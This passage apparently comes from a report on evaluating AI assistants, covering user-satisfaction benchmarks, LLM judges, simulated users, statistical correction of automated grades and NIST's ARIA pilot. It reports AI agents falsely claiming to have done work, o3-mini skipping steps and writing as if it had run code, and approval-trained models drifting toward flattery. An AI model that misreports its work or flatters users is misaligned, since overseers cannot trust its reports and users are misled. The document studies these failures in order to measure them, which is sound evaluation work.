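For the judging task, the researchers used 1,000 replies with positive feedback and 1,000 with negative feedback. They gave 26 models the conversation and the reply, and asked whether the user would be satisfied. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time. It recognised 89.1% of the good replies but only 61.5% of the bad ones. GPT-5.2 recognised the most bad replies, 65.1%, while DeepSeek V3 recognised 11.6%.

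Half the replies in this test were bad, which is probably a much larger share than in ordinary use. If 100 of every 1,000 replies were bad, Opus 4.7 with the same accuracy would catch about 62 of them but wrongly flag 98 good replies, so about three in five of its warnings would be false. A developer could still use it to select conversations for people to read, but not to decide which users were unhappy.

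People found the task hard too. Three experts with experience in customer service judged 50 replies each and were right 66%, 74% and 68% of the time. They caught 72–76% of the bad replies, more than any of the 26 models, but rejected more of the good ones. Their mistakes may mean that a transcript often doesn't reveal what the user felt, or that some labels are wrong.

Hong and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict whether a user would approve of a reply, using about 17,000 replies that other users had liked or disliked. The model was right 77.2% of the time and caught 72.4% of the bad replies. They used it to grade other models' replies to the 4,900 difficult requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 57.1% of its replies graded as good, compared with 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 41.2% for GPT-5.5.

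Newer models tended to do better, but the correlation between release date and score was only 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.85. The researchers also graded nine models' replies on three established English benchmarks. The rank correlations with UXBench, calculated from their results, were between about 0.5 and 0.7. Models that scored higher on these general tests usually scored higher on UXBench too, though with many exceptions. But the same reward model graded all four sets of replies, so these correlations don't show how well the benchmarks' usual scores predict user experience.

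The grades depend on the accuracy of the reward model. In a check of only 30 pairs of replies, human experts preferred the reply the model had labelled good to the one it had labelled bad 83.3% of the time. A follow-up paper, *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), trained a similar model on likes and dislikes and tested it on 800 pairs of replies with known user preferences. This model chose correctly 52.75% of the time, barely better than guessing, although ties counted against it. A model trained to compare two replies directly was right 76.9% of the time, and people were right 82.7% of the time.

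That was a different test, so it doesn't invalidate the UXBench scores. But small gaps between models' UXBench scores are weak evidence that users would notice a difference.

### What users complain about

*UXBench Pro* contains 1,000 cases from sessions with explicit negative feedback. In 63.8% of them, the main problem was that the reply was too long, misread what the user wanted, or left the task incomplete. Factual errors accounted for only 6.8%. In the original *UXBench*, verbosity was the largest category of failure, at 34.3%, compared with 11% for factual errors.

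User complaints are good evidence that accuracy tests omit much of what annoys people, but they don't show that factual errors are rare, because people can complain only about errors they notice. Suppose an assistant gives 100 replies that are too long and 100 that contain a false claim. If users object to 90 of the long replies but notice only 10 of the false claims, length will seem nine times as big a problem. Experts who check the facts can find the 90 false claims that users missed.

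The common complaints may also be harder to fix. When Hong and colleagues had seven newer assistants answer the same requests, their reward model rated the new reply satisfactory in 54.8% of cases where the original had factual errors, but only 32.8% where it was too long. Improving accuracy alone would leave many of these users dissatisfied.

### The users who stay silent

Silent users, who gave little or no explicit feedback, made up 65.6% of the users in *UXBench Pro*, and they may want different things from users who give more. The researchers compared replies written with and without a short profile of the user, including details such as age group, education and region. Their reward model, which was also given the profile, predicted that users who gave a lot of feedback would prefer the personalised reply 62.8% of the time, compared with 39.5% for silent users. A company that relied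 on explicit feedback might therefore add personalisation that most of its users don't want. However, these are a model's predictions, and silent users provide little feedback for checking them.

A user who stops replying may be satisfied with the answer or may have given up. In a sample of 2,000 complaints from the UXBench logs, more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded badly to the complaint. A count of later complaints would miss these users' continuing dissatisfaction.

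Both benchmarks also come from users of one Chinese assistant who agreed to share their conversations. Preferences about length and tone could easily differ in another language, at work, or among people who refuse to share their data.

### When users ask for more agreement

A reward model trained on approval could learn to favour flattery, as happened in OpenAI's training. Hong and colleagues found that replies to complaints did better with natural, direct openings such as "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate" than with a formal apology. Such a reply is good if the user is right but sycophantic if the user is wrong, and approval alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

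Complaints can also push developers toward more validating models. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

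When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested again, partly because they found its newer model cold. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. The protest showed how strongly some users felt, but not how many others agreed or whether the model was good for its users.

To study wellbeing, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may have used it more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. But the result does make a rising return rate poor evidence that an assistant is serving its users better.

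## Language models standing in for experts and users

Expert grading is slow, and most users of a live product never report how well it served them. Developers therefore often use language models in place of both experts and users. An LLM judge grades the output, and a user simulator plays the user in a test conversation. Both work far faster than people, but their results are useful only if they respond much as people would. Researchers can check this by comparing how the model and people respond to the same cases.

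### How a judge works from a rubric

The company with the minutes assistant could use a judge to look for false reports of work, where the assistant claims to have done something it hasn't. For each session, a program would send the judge a prompt containing:

- the definition of a false report, including the borderline cases that the two human labellers settled
- the whole conversation
- a log of what the assistant actually did
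- an instruction to give a short reason and then answer yes or no

"I've emailed the team" looks the same in a transcript whether or not the assistant sent the email, so without the log even an excellent judge model could only guess.

A judge can also score an output on a scale or choose the better of two. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried both formats on proposals for AI safety research. For the paired comparison, the model saw two proposals and gave the probability that each was better. For the scale, it scored one proposal at a time from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the scores.

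Showing a model two proposals together introduces an order bias that scoring them separately avoids. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of a pair, the models' estimates of the probability that a given proposal was better changed by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers averaged the two orders, which cancels a simple preference for one position, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate.

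### When 97% agreement means nothing

When a fault is rare, a judge can agree with people in almost every session without ever detecting the fault, so counting agreements is not enough to check a judge. In the earlier example, people found false reports in 6 of 200 sessions. Suppose the company tries two judges, A, which never reports a fault, and B, which catches four of the six and raises four false alarms. Both agree with people on 194 of the 200 sessions.

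| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| False reports caught, out of 6 | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms in the other 194 sessions | 0 | 4 |
| Raw agreement with people | 97% | 97% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 97% | 93.24% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

The two judges differ on Cohen's kappa, which the company used earlier to compare its two human labellers. Judge B answers yes in 4% of sessions and people answer yes in 3%. Random answers at those rates would agree 93.24% of the time, almost always because both were no. Judge B's observed agreement is 97%, so its kappa is (0.97 − 0.9324) ÷ (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.56. Judge A's observed agreement is no better than chance, so its kappa is 0.

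Kappa doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. Four of judge B's eight warnings are wrong, which hardly matters if somebody rereads those eight sessions. The two false reports it missed are a bigger problem, because nobody would have a reason to check them.

Developers should also compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. By the earlier estimate, each GDPval grader gave the profession's majority verdict about 82% of the time. A perfect judge, which always gave that verdict, would therefore agree with any single grader only about 82% of the time. A developer might conclude that this judge was wrong in nearly a fifth of cases, even though the grader made all the errors. Comparing the judge with the majority of several experts reduces this problem.

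### Forty-eight thousand conversations without a user

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues use language models in place of both experts and users. They aim to measure effects that ordinary benchmarks don't, such as how assistants affect people's learning, health and relationships. Their 809 metrics, drawn from 26 benchmarks, each describe an observable behaviour and class it as beneficial, such as helping a student reason towards their own solution, or harmful. The researchers simulated 48,540 conversations with ten models, six for each combination of metric and model, and an LLM judge scored them.

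The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable one in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. The ranking also changed with the weights given to different metrics, as in the earlier example with models A and B.

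Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts review some of the judge's verdicts. The majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of these cases, with a kappa of 0.667. Chance agreement was therefore 50%, so the 83.3% is not inflated as judge A's 97% was.

An error rate of one in six can still distort the scores. Suppose that the expert majority is always right and that the judge misclassifies harmful and harmless conversations at the same rate. If a model behaved harmfully in 5% of conversations, the judge would report about 20%, because it would wrongly flag a sixth of the harmless ones. If another model behaved harmfully in 35%, the judge would report 40%. The judge would rank the two models correctly, but it would shrink the gap between them from 30 points to 20 and report four times the safer model's true rate of harmful behaviour. If the judge flagged some models less readily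 than others, the ranking could change too.

The expert review tested whether the judge could recognise a behaviour in a transcript. It couldn't test whether the behaviour helped students learn, because no students took part. ImpactBench relies on existing research to link behaviour to learning, and asks anyone who proposes a new metric to justify it with published or empirical findings. This is a sensible way to choose metrics, but a study finding that a certain kind of hint helped students in one course would not show that a model giving more such hints would help its users by the same amount. The scores are best read as measures of the model's behaviour, and its effect on people still needs to be tested.

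### Judging research proposals that experts disagree about

The ImpactBench experts judged whether a described behaviour had occurred. Judgements made without such a description, such as whether a research idea is worth pursuing, are harder to automate. Baig and colleagues study these judgements because AI companies may want models to do more of the AI safety research, and much of that research has no answer that a program can check.

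Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, with four assigned to each question. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes to score each proposal alone and four to discuss it.

Baig and colleagues tested whether the resulting preferences were more than personal taste by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two others who had discussed the same proposals separately. This table shows how often they preferred the same proposal, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

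| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Across all the judgements, agreement was no better than chance, and discussion didn't improve it. Only researchers who were strongly confident after the discussion clearly agreed with outsiders, and that result comes from just 65 comparisons. In 17% of the disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal. Others were about substance, such as how well a technique would work (23%) or how to weigh importance against novelty and practicality (21%).

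For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate combines scores from different people, which adds noise. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

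The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, which is only just distinguishable from guessing. Someone tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would have about a 4% chance of scoring that well, and among 19 such people, at least one would do so about half the time. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and made a similar gain when it scored proposals separately, so its result probably isn't all luck. The other 18 models' scores were compatible with guessing.

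Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is clearly worse than guessing. The rubric asked both the human researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

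This fault would be easy to miss because the judge had the right instructions and could give a plausible reason for each choice, yet it was applying a criterion that, under the rubric, it should have played down. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences did not reliably fix the problem. It helped only some models, and the models often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked.

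The comparison with people is also somewhat uneven. The labels came from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone. Because the benchmark leaves out pairs on which researchers were unsure, the researchers' 77% agreement applies to relatively clear cases. On ordinary pairs, they agreed about half the time, as expected by chance, so there was no reliable expert opinion for a model to match.

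### Using results instead of opinions

If a judge disagrees with experts, the experts may be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so the benchmark can't show which would have led to good research.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores research decisions by their results. Each model receives a fixed problem in AI research, designs experiments and interprets the outcomes. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments, so that models that program better don't gain an advantage. Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same eight tasks and used the best expert attempt at each as the baseline. A model that reached the expert's score with half the computing time would count as twice as skilled as the expert.

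The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs. But its predecessor, Opus 5, scored near chance on TASTE.

These results are compatible because choosing between proposals is a different skill from designing experiments for a problem somebody else has chosen. They show that a model's poor agreement with experts on one kind of research judgement is weak evidence about its ability at another. When researchers can measure how good the results are, they can check both the model and the experts against them. Sherburn could do this because each task fitted within 40 hours of computing on a high-end chip. But much safety research concerns risks from systems that don't exist yet, so expert opinion may be the only available check on a model's judgements.

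### Teaching a model to ask like a person

A user simulator should reproduce what people do, including their mistakes. Chang and colleagues built one for ChatBench, their trial in which people answered exam questions with a chatbot's help. The simulator receives a question, writes the user's messages to the chatbot, reads the replies and chooses an answer. Repeating this many times gives a simulated accuracy for each question, which the researchers could compare with that of real people using the same chatbot.

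Simulating a user who sends the chatbot the whole question would add nothing to testing the chatbot alone. Real participants often left out the answer options or asked about something slightly different, and these habits caused many of their errors. Chang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the simulator on some of the real conversations, then tested it on questions that were not in its training data.

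Training the simulator raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy by 0.22 to 0.26, a large gain. The trained simulator also did better than the other methods tested.

This is the best evidence here that simulated users can be made more realistic, but it depended on a human trial. The 7,336 real conversations in ChatBench were needed both to train the simulator and to measure the improvement. The held-out questions came from the same five exam subjects as the training data, and the conversations involved the same two chatbots. A developer would want to know how people will use a new assistant on new kinds of task, and people may behave differently with an assistant that asks them questions or works by itself. The simulator also learned from people who couldn't paste text, so it would probably be a poor model of those who can.

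### Simulated people who change their minds too often

Developers often fear that simulated users are too patient, too clear about what they want and too quick to accept what the assistant tells them. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on opinions. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK rated their agreement with statements about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models each simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and initial opinion.

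Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias towards agreement or disagreement in the final opinions they predicted, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias, about 0.01 points on a five-point scale, yet its predictions for individual people were off by 0.82 points on average. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by 0.64. Either model might be adequate for a developer who needed only the average opinion, but neither would be much use for identifying the people an argument had failed to persuade.

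Real people were also more likely than simulated ones to keep exactly the same opinion after reading the comments, but when they did change it, they tended to change it more. Most of the models produced too few people who ended up with extreme views. In a conversation with an assistant, a simulated user like this might gradually come to agree over several messages when a real user would not have changed their mind at all. Many ChatBench participants kept their own answers even when GPT-4o correctly disagreed with them, and a simulator whose users agreed too easily would miss those failures.

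The experiment supports the concern about over-cooperative users only indirectly, because it involved reading comments rather than using an assistant. It provides no evidence about patience or clarity, for instance.

In this experiment, all six models failed to reproduce people's initial opinions, or the later changes in them, when they had to invent the initial opinions from demographic details and personality scores. These details had no consistent effect on accuracy even when the models were given the real starting opinions. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that describing a simulated user as, for example, an anxious and conscientious 45-year-old nurse makes the user realistic. The nurse's existing beliefs about the question would probably help more, but a developer would have to ask real nurses to learn what those are.

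Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift". In a simulation with several rounds, each round after the first starts from the opinions the model produced in the previous one. Even if the first round starts with real data, later rounds depend more and more on the model's errors. Long conversations with a simulated user could have the same problem.

### What models can do that panels cannot

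Despite these faults, some tests would be impractical without simulated users. At five minutes each, ImpactBench's 48,540 conversations would have taken people about 4,000 hours, and experts would then have had to grade the transcripts. Even that total includes only six conversations per metric and model, which is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of metrics but too few to measure how one model does on a single metric.

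Developers can also repeat the same simulated test on a new version of an assistant. A person who has already tried to plan a holiday with the old version knows more the second time, so the comparison isn't fair. A simulator can start again with no memory of the first attempt. This advantage depends on keeping the simulator and the judge fixed. If a company upgrades its judge at the same time as its assistant, it can't tell which upgrade changed the score.

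Some tests would also be unethical with real participants. Researchers can't expose a distressed teenager to an assistant that might encourage self-harm, but they can simulate the conversation and see what the assistant does. The simulation would still be a more reliable guide to the assistant's behaviour than to how a real teenager would react.

Stand-ins can also improve, as the ChatBench simulator did with training and Fable 5 did with more time to reason. But the judging results so far give little reason to expect stand-ins to improve automatically as models become more capable. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on TASTE, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents at the time. In the opinion experiment, the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash predicted people's final opinions at least as well as the much larger Claude Opus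 4.6, and better than GPT-5.2.

### Errors that more runs cannot find

A blind spot that the judge shares with the assistant is the hardest problem to detect. Suppose an assistant makes 100 factual errors, and a judge with unrelated weaknesses misses 30 of them. A judge trained on data similar to the assistant's might miss 80, because it has picked up many of the same falsehoods. It would then give the assistant a higher score only because it missed more errors. High agreement with experts on other cases would not rule this out, since the experts might have checked few errors of this kind.

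Some evidence suggests that model judges are lenient. Hardt notes that they favour their own output, and on UXBench, all 26 models recognised a smaller share of disliked replies than any of the three human experts did. Neither finding shows how often a judge and an assistant overlook the same factual error. Measuring that would require experts to check the outputs that both had accepted.

Simulated users can also share blind spots with one another. The formula for the chance that n testers find a problem assumes that the testers are independent, but a thousand simulated users may all be the same model given different descriptions. If that model never mistakes a saved draft for a sent email, even a million simulated conversations won't reveal this misunderstanding. Twenty real people would probably reveal it if it affected one user in ten.

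The opinion experiment gives a reason to expect this lack of variety. People disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, and some ranked a comment first that others ranked last. The simulated participants' judgments varied much less, even though each was given a different person's details. Using several unrelated models as simulators should add some variety, but models trained on similar text may still share habits.

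A developer can grade some outputs by hand, use those grades to correct the judge's average error, and leave the rest to the judge. Because of the limit Hardt describes, this saves at most half of the human labels when the model under test is at least as good as the judge. The method therefore helps least with the strongest new models, which developers also have the least experience evaluating.

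## Designing tests that combine benchmarks with human trials

A company can let people discover how an assistant fails and then have programs count the failures. For the maker of the minutes assistant, the work might run in a cycle:

1. Experienced minute-takers try the assistant on difficult meetings and keep every transcript.
2. The company groups the failures they find into categories and writes a definition of each.
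3. Programmers write a check for each category, using ordinary code where a fixed rule will do and an LLM judge where it won't.
4. Experts label a fresh set of sessions, and the company measures how well each check matches their labels.
5. The company runs the checks on thousands of sessions and on every new version.
6. Experts read a new batch of sessions, looking for failures that the checks missed or that nobody has defined yet, and the cycle starts again.

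For each check, the company needs to measure what share of bad outputs it catches and what share of good ones it wrongly rejects. How much each matters depends on what the check is for. If it blocks bad minutes before anyone sees them, every wrong rejection makes the assistant redo good work. If 30 of 1,000 sessions produce bad minutes, a check that wrongly rejects 10% of good minutes would block 97 of the 970 good ones. The same check might still be useful in a daily report that somebody reads.

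At least some of the sessions in the last step should be chosen at random, because flagged sessions can't reveal a failure that no check is designed to detect. By the formula for the number of testers, a random sample of 59 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs in 5% of all sessions.

Experts should judge some qualities throughout the evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), advises evaluators to treat the choice to automate as a separate design decision, because automation favours qualities that a machine can easily score. It also advises them to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

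### Criteria that change as people grade

The cycle has to repeat partly because people don't fully know their own criteria until they have read some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool that turns criteria into automated checks. The professionals judged how well a model had picked out the names mentioned in tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began by rejecting any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after reading more lists they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

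Drift can also expose disagreements that the wording of a criterion had hidden. Everyone wanted the output to contain no hashtags. But if a tweet mentioned "#Nike", one participant wanted the output to omit the name Nike entirely, while another wanted to keep the name without the symbol. The tool gave both participants the same check, which looked for the hashtag character. The check matched the second participant's grades but not the first's, and further grading would not have fixed the mismatch.

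A company that finalizes its rubric before anyone has read the outputs will probably leave out faults that matter. But if it changes the rubric halfway through a comparison, it can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the assistant or the rubric. It could revise the criteria during a pilot batch, then freeze them for the comparison and give that version a number. If a later round changes a definition, experts would need to regrade some of the old outputs under the new definition.

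When graders relax a criterion from "all" to "most", they may have worked out what they really wanted, or they may have got used to a model that keeps failing. It would be sensible to record the reason for each change and have somebody who didn't build the assistant approve it. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they see.

### Correcting many automated scores with a few expert ones

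Suppose the company wants to know what share of its minutes an expert would accept. Its automated grader can score thousands of outputs but makes mistakes, and its experts have time for only a hundred. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a way to combine the two:

corrected pass rate = automated pass rate on a large sample − average of (automated score − expert score) on a double-graded sample

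A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The last term estimates how much the grader overrates the assistant, and subtracting it removes the bias. The method requires no assumptions about how the grader works, but the double-graded outputs should be a random sample of the same kind of work.

Say the grader passes 62% of 1,000 outputs. In 100 others, it passes 60, and experts pass 36 of those 60 and no others. The grader has made 24 false passes, so it overrates the assistant by 24 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 62% − 24% = 38%. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another, is

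√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 points. Without the grader, the 100 expert grades would give an estimate of 36% with a standard error of 4.8 points. The thousand automated scores have barely improved on that. More of them wouldn't help much either, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the grader's errors. With 100,000 automated scores, the standard error would still be 4.3 points.

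A better grader changes the result considerably:

| | 24 false passes in 100 | 5 false passes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated pass rate on 1,000 outputs | 62% | 62% |
| Expert pass rate on 100 outputs | 36% | 55% |
| Corrected estimate | 38% | 57% |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 4.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Standard error of the expert grades alone | 4.8 points | 5.0 points |

Without a grader, the company would need about 350 expert grades to match the corrected estimate in the second case, but only about 112 in the first. A poor grader therefore saves little expert time, even if it is cheap to run.

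*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) summarises power tuning, a refinement that gets more from a weak grader by giving its scores less than full weight. The estimate becomes the expert pass rate plus a fraction of the difference between the two automated pass rates. The best fraction for the poor grader is about 0.55, which gives 36% + 0.55 × (62% − 60%), or about 37%. The standard error falls to 3.9 points, as if the experts had graded about 150 outputs.

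### How good the grader has to be

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what a grader is worth with power tuning. If experts grade n outputs out of a total of N, and ρ is the correlation between the automated and expert scores, the result is about as precise as this number of expert grades:

n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N))

ρ² is 0.375 for the poor grader, which gives 152, and 0.81 for the better one, which gives 386. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, and that a company should rely on its expert grades alone when ρ² is below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert grades for each version of the assistant.

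Some real judges would fall short of this. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between two chatbot replies. If each reply in a pair was equally likely to win and the judge erred equally often in each direction, ρ² would be about 0.13. Even an unlimited supply of such judgements would then add only as much precision as collecting about 15% more human votes.

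Raw agreement is again a poor guide to how many expert grades a judge can save. Suppose experts accept 90% of an excellent assistant's outputs. The judge also passes 90%, but it misses half of the bad outputs and wrongly rejects as many good ones, so it agrees with the experts on 90% of outputs. Then ρ² is about 0.2, and 100 expert grades plus 1,000 automated ones are worth only about 122 expert grades. The poor grader in the earlier example was worth more, even though it agreed with experts on just 76% of outputs. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved the general limit on such savings that Hardt describes, and found that the savings in practice were even smaller.

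### Comparing two versions with the same judge

A judge's bias does the most damage when it affects two versions differently. Arawjo imagines a student who tells an interview-practice assistant to write more plainly. The student runs 60 practice sessions with and without the new instructions, and the judge finds no real difference. But this judge rewards length and the new instructions make replies shorter, so its bias could hide an improvement.

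A biased judge can also find differences that don't exist, even if it agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rubric scores, for most measures of agreement, this risk was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge makes few random errors, so a small, consistent preference for one version looks like solid evidence. For pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the 5% the test should allow.

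The company therefore needs double-graded outputs from both versions. It can't reuse last year's correction of 24 points, since the new version may make different mistakes. It also shouldn't improve the judge's prompt with the outputs it will later use for the correction, because the judge would then do unusually well on those outputs and the company would underestimate the judge's errors on other outputs.

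### Checking how an agent did the work

Process evaluation checks the steps an agent takes as well as the result. An agent that searches websites, edits files and sends messages can reach a correct result in an unacceptable way, and the finished work may not reveal risks like the one Ho noticed while watching his browser agent.

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) assesses how an agent works through each task with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. In one task, the agent must identify a particular Formula 1 race and find how many points drivers older than 28 scored in it. The 12 questions for this task include whether the agent looked up the season's calendar, named the right race, and ran code to add up the points. An LLM judge reads the complete record, including every tool use, and the compliance score is the share of questions it answers with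 yes. Evaluators can give risky omissions more weight.

On this task, GPT-4.1 found the correct answer but added up the points without running code, which reduced its weighted score to 84%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97% but misidentified some drivers and got the answer wrong. o3-mini also got the answer wrong and scored 25%. It skipped the calendar, named the wrong race and wrote as if it had run code.

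Agents can also rank differently by answer than by process. On 15 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for research assistants, o3-mini answered 40% correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 33%, a difference of one question. But o3-mini passed 52% of the process checks, compared with 71% for GPT-4.1-mini. A buyer who looked at accuracy alone would slightly prefer the agent that more often skipped or faked its steps. The judge matched human labels on at least 94% of the checks. Chance can't explain that agreement for o3-mini, because it passed only about half of the checks.

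An agent may lose marks on a checklist for a harmless shortcut, such as adding up a handful of numbers without running code. A better agent might also lose marks for using a good method that the checklist's writers never considered. Process checks make most sense where the method itself matters. The minutes company might require its assistant to confirm the recipients before sending anything, and to check the mail system's response before reporting that it has sent an email. It has no reason to prescribe the order in which the assistant reads the recording.

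### Three levels of testing at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining scripted tests with human ones in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels: model testing to confirm that an application does what it is supposed to do, red teaming to stress it, and field testing to see how people use it normally. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application did at least one of three jobs: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals, or planning travel.

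All three levels of testing covered the same tasks. For the meal planner, model testing used a fixed series of requests for hamburgers and hot dogs, adapted in turn for a vegetarian, a $50 budget, a nut allergy and a person with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the application suggest forbidden ingredients or withhold recipes it should have given. Field testers planned a meal of their own, chatted until they felt they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators then assessed the conversations from every level.

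NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk that the application won't do its job properly:

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

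Levels can be compared within a column but not across columns, because each application did a different job. Scripted tests alone would have made the travel planner and the TV guide look better than they did with people, and the meal planner look much worse. Annotators scored the meal planner's basic functionality at 9.00 in the scripted tests and 1.88 in the field tests.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three possible reasons: users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the application may handle automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The first can't be the whole explanation, since annotators also read the field tests and rated them far better than the scripted ones (3.56 against 6.30). The last seems plausible, because few people revise the same barbecue plan for a new guest in every message. But the scripted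 scores come from small samples, so chance may also have contributed.

The TV guide shows why ARIA collects both users' opinions and annotators' labels. Field testers reported no spoilers and typically rated the guide's helpfulness and completeness in the middle of the scale, but annotators recorded some rule violations in the same conversations. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation, and a user may not notice it. However, in 111 of the 741 cases where annotators considered whether an application had broken its rules, they could not tell.

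Taking the highest score as the overall result prevents two good levels from hiding a bad one. An average would have given the meal planner 4.2 instead of 6.3. However, this method also allows the noisiest level to determine the result. The pilot had only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and its scores have no margins of error, so Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the applications. The pilot does show that one organisation can run all three levels on the same jobs, and that results can differ enough between levels to change a decision. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that the programme does not certify products.

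### When a human trial is worth its cost

Expert grading of a random sample is fairly cheap, and most companies could do it routinely. A trial in which people use the assistant takes far more time, so a company needs a reason to run one.

The clearest reason to run a human trial is high stakes. If a board will treat the assistant's minutes as the legal record of its decisions, one mistake could cost more than the trial. A trial also makes sense when the result depends on what users ask and which answers they believe, as it did in ChatBench, because evaluators can't learn that result from finished outputs. A third reason is that the assistant will soon be put to a new use, such as handovers between hospital shifts, for which the company has no past failures to build checks from and no conversations to train a simulated user on.

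Some qualities can't be assessed by any available automated grader, such as whether the minutes of a tense meeting are tactful. People can judge these if they agree with one another reasonably well. If they disagree, as with the research proposals in TASTE, more opinions will not settle the matter, and the company should look for a result to measure instead, such as how often colleagues ask for a correction.

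The value of a trial also depends on whether it could change a decision. Suppose that choosing the wrong assistant would cost a firm $400,000 over the life of a contract, and that existing evidence leaves a 30% chance of choosing wrongly. A trial that would halve that chance is worth up to 0.15 × $400,000, or $60,000. If the firm would buy the same assistant whatever the result, the trial is worth nothing to that decision.

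### Who should take part

Participants should resemble the people who will use the assistant, including those who are bad at using it. If participants might refuse to work without AI, the company can compare the new assistant with the one they already use, much as METR did in its pilot.

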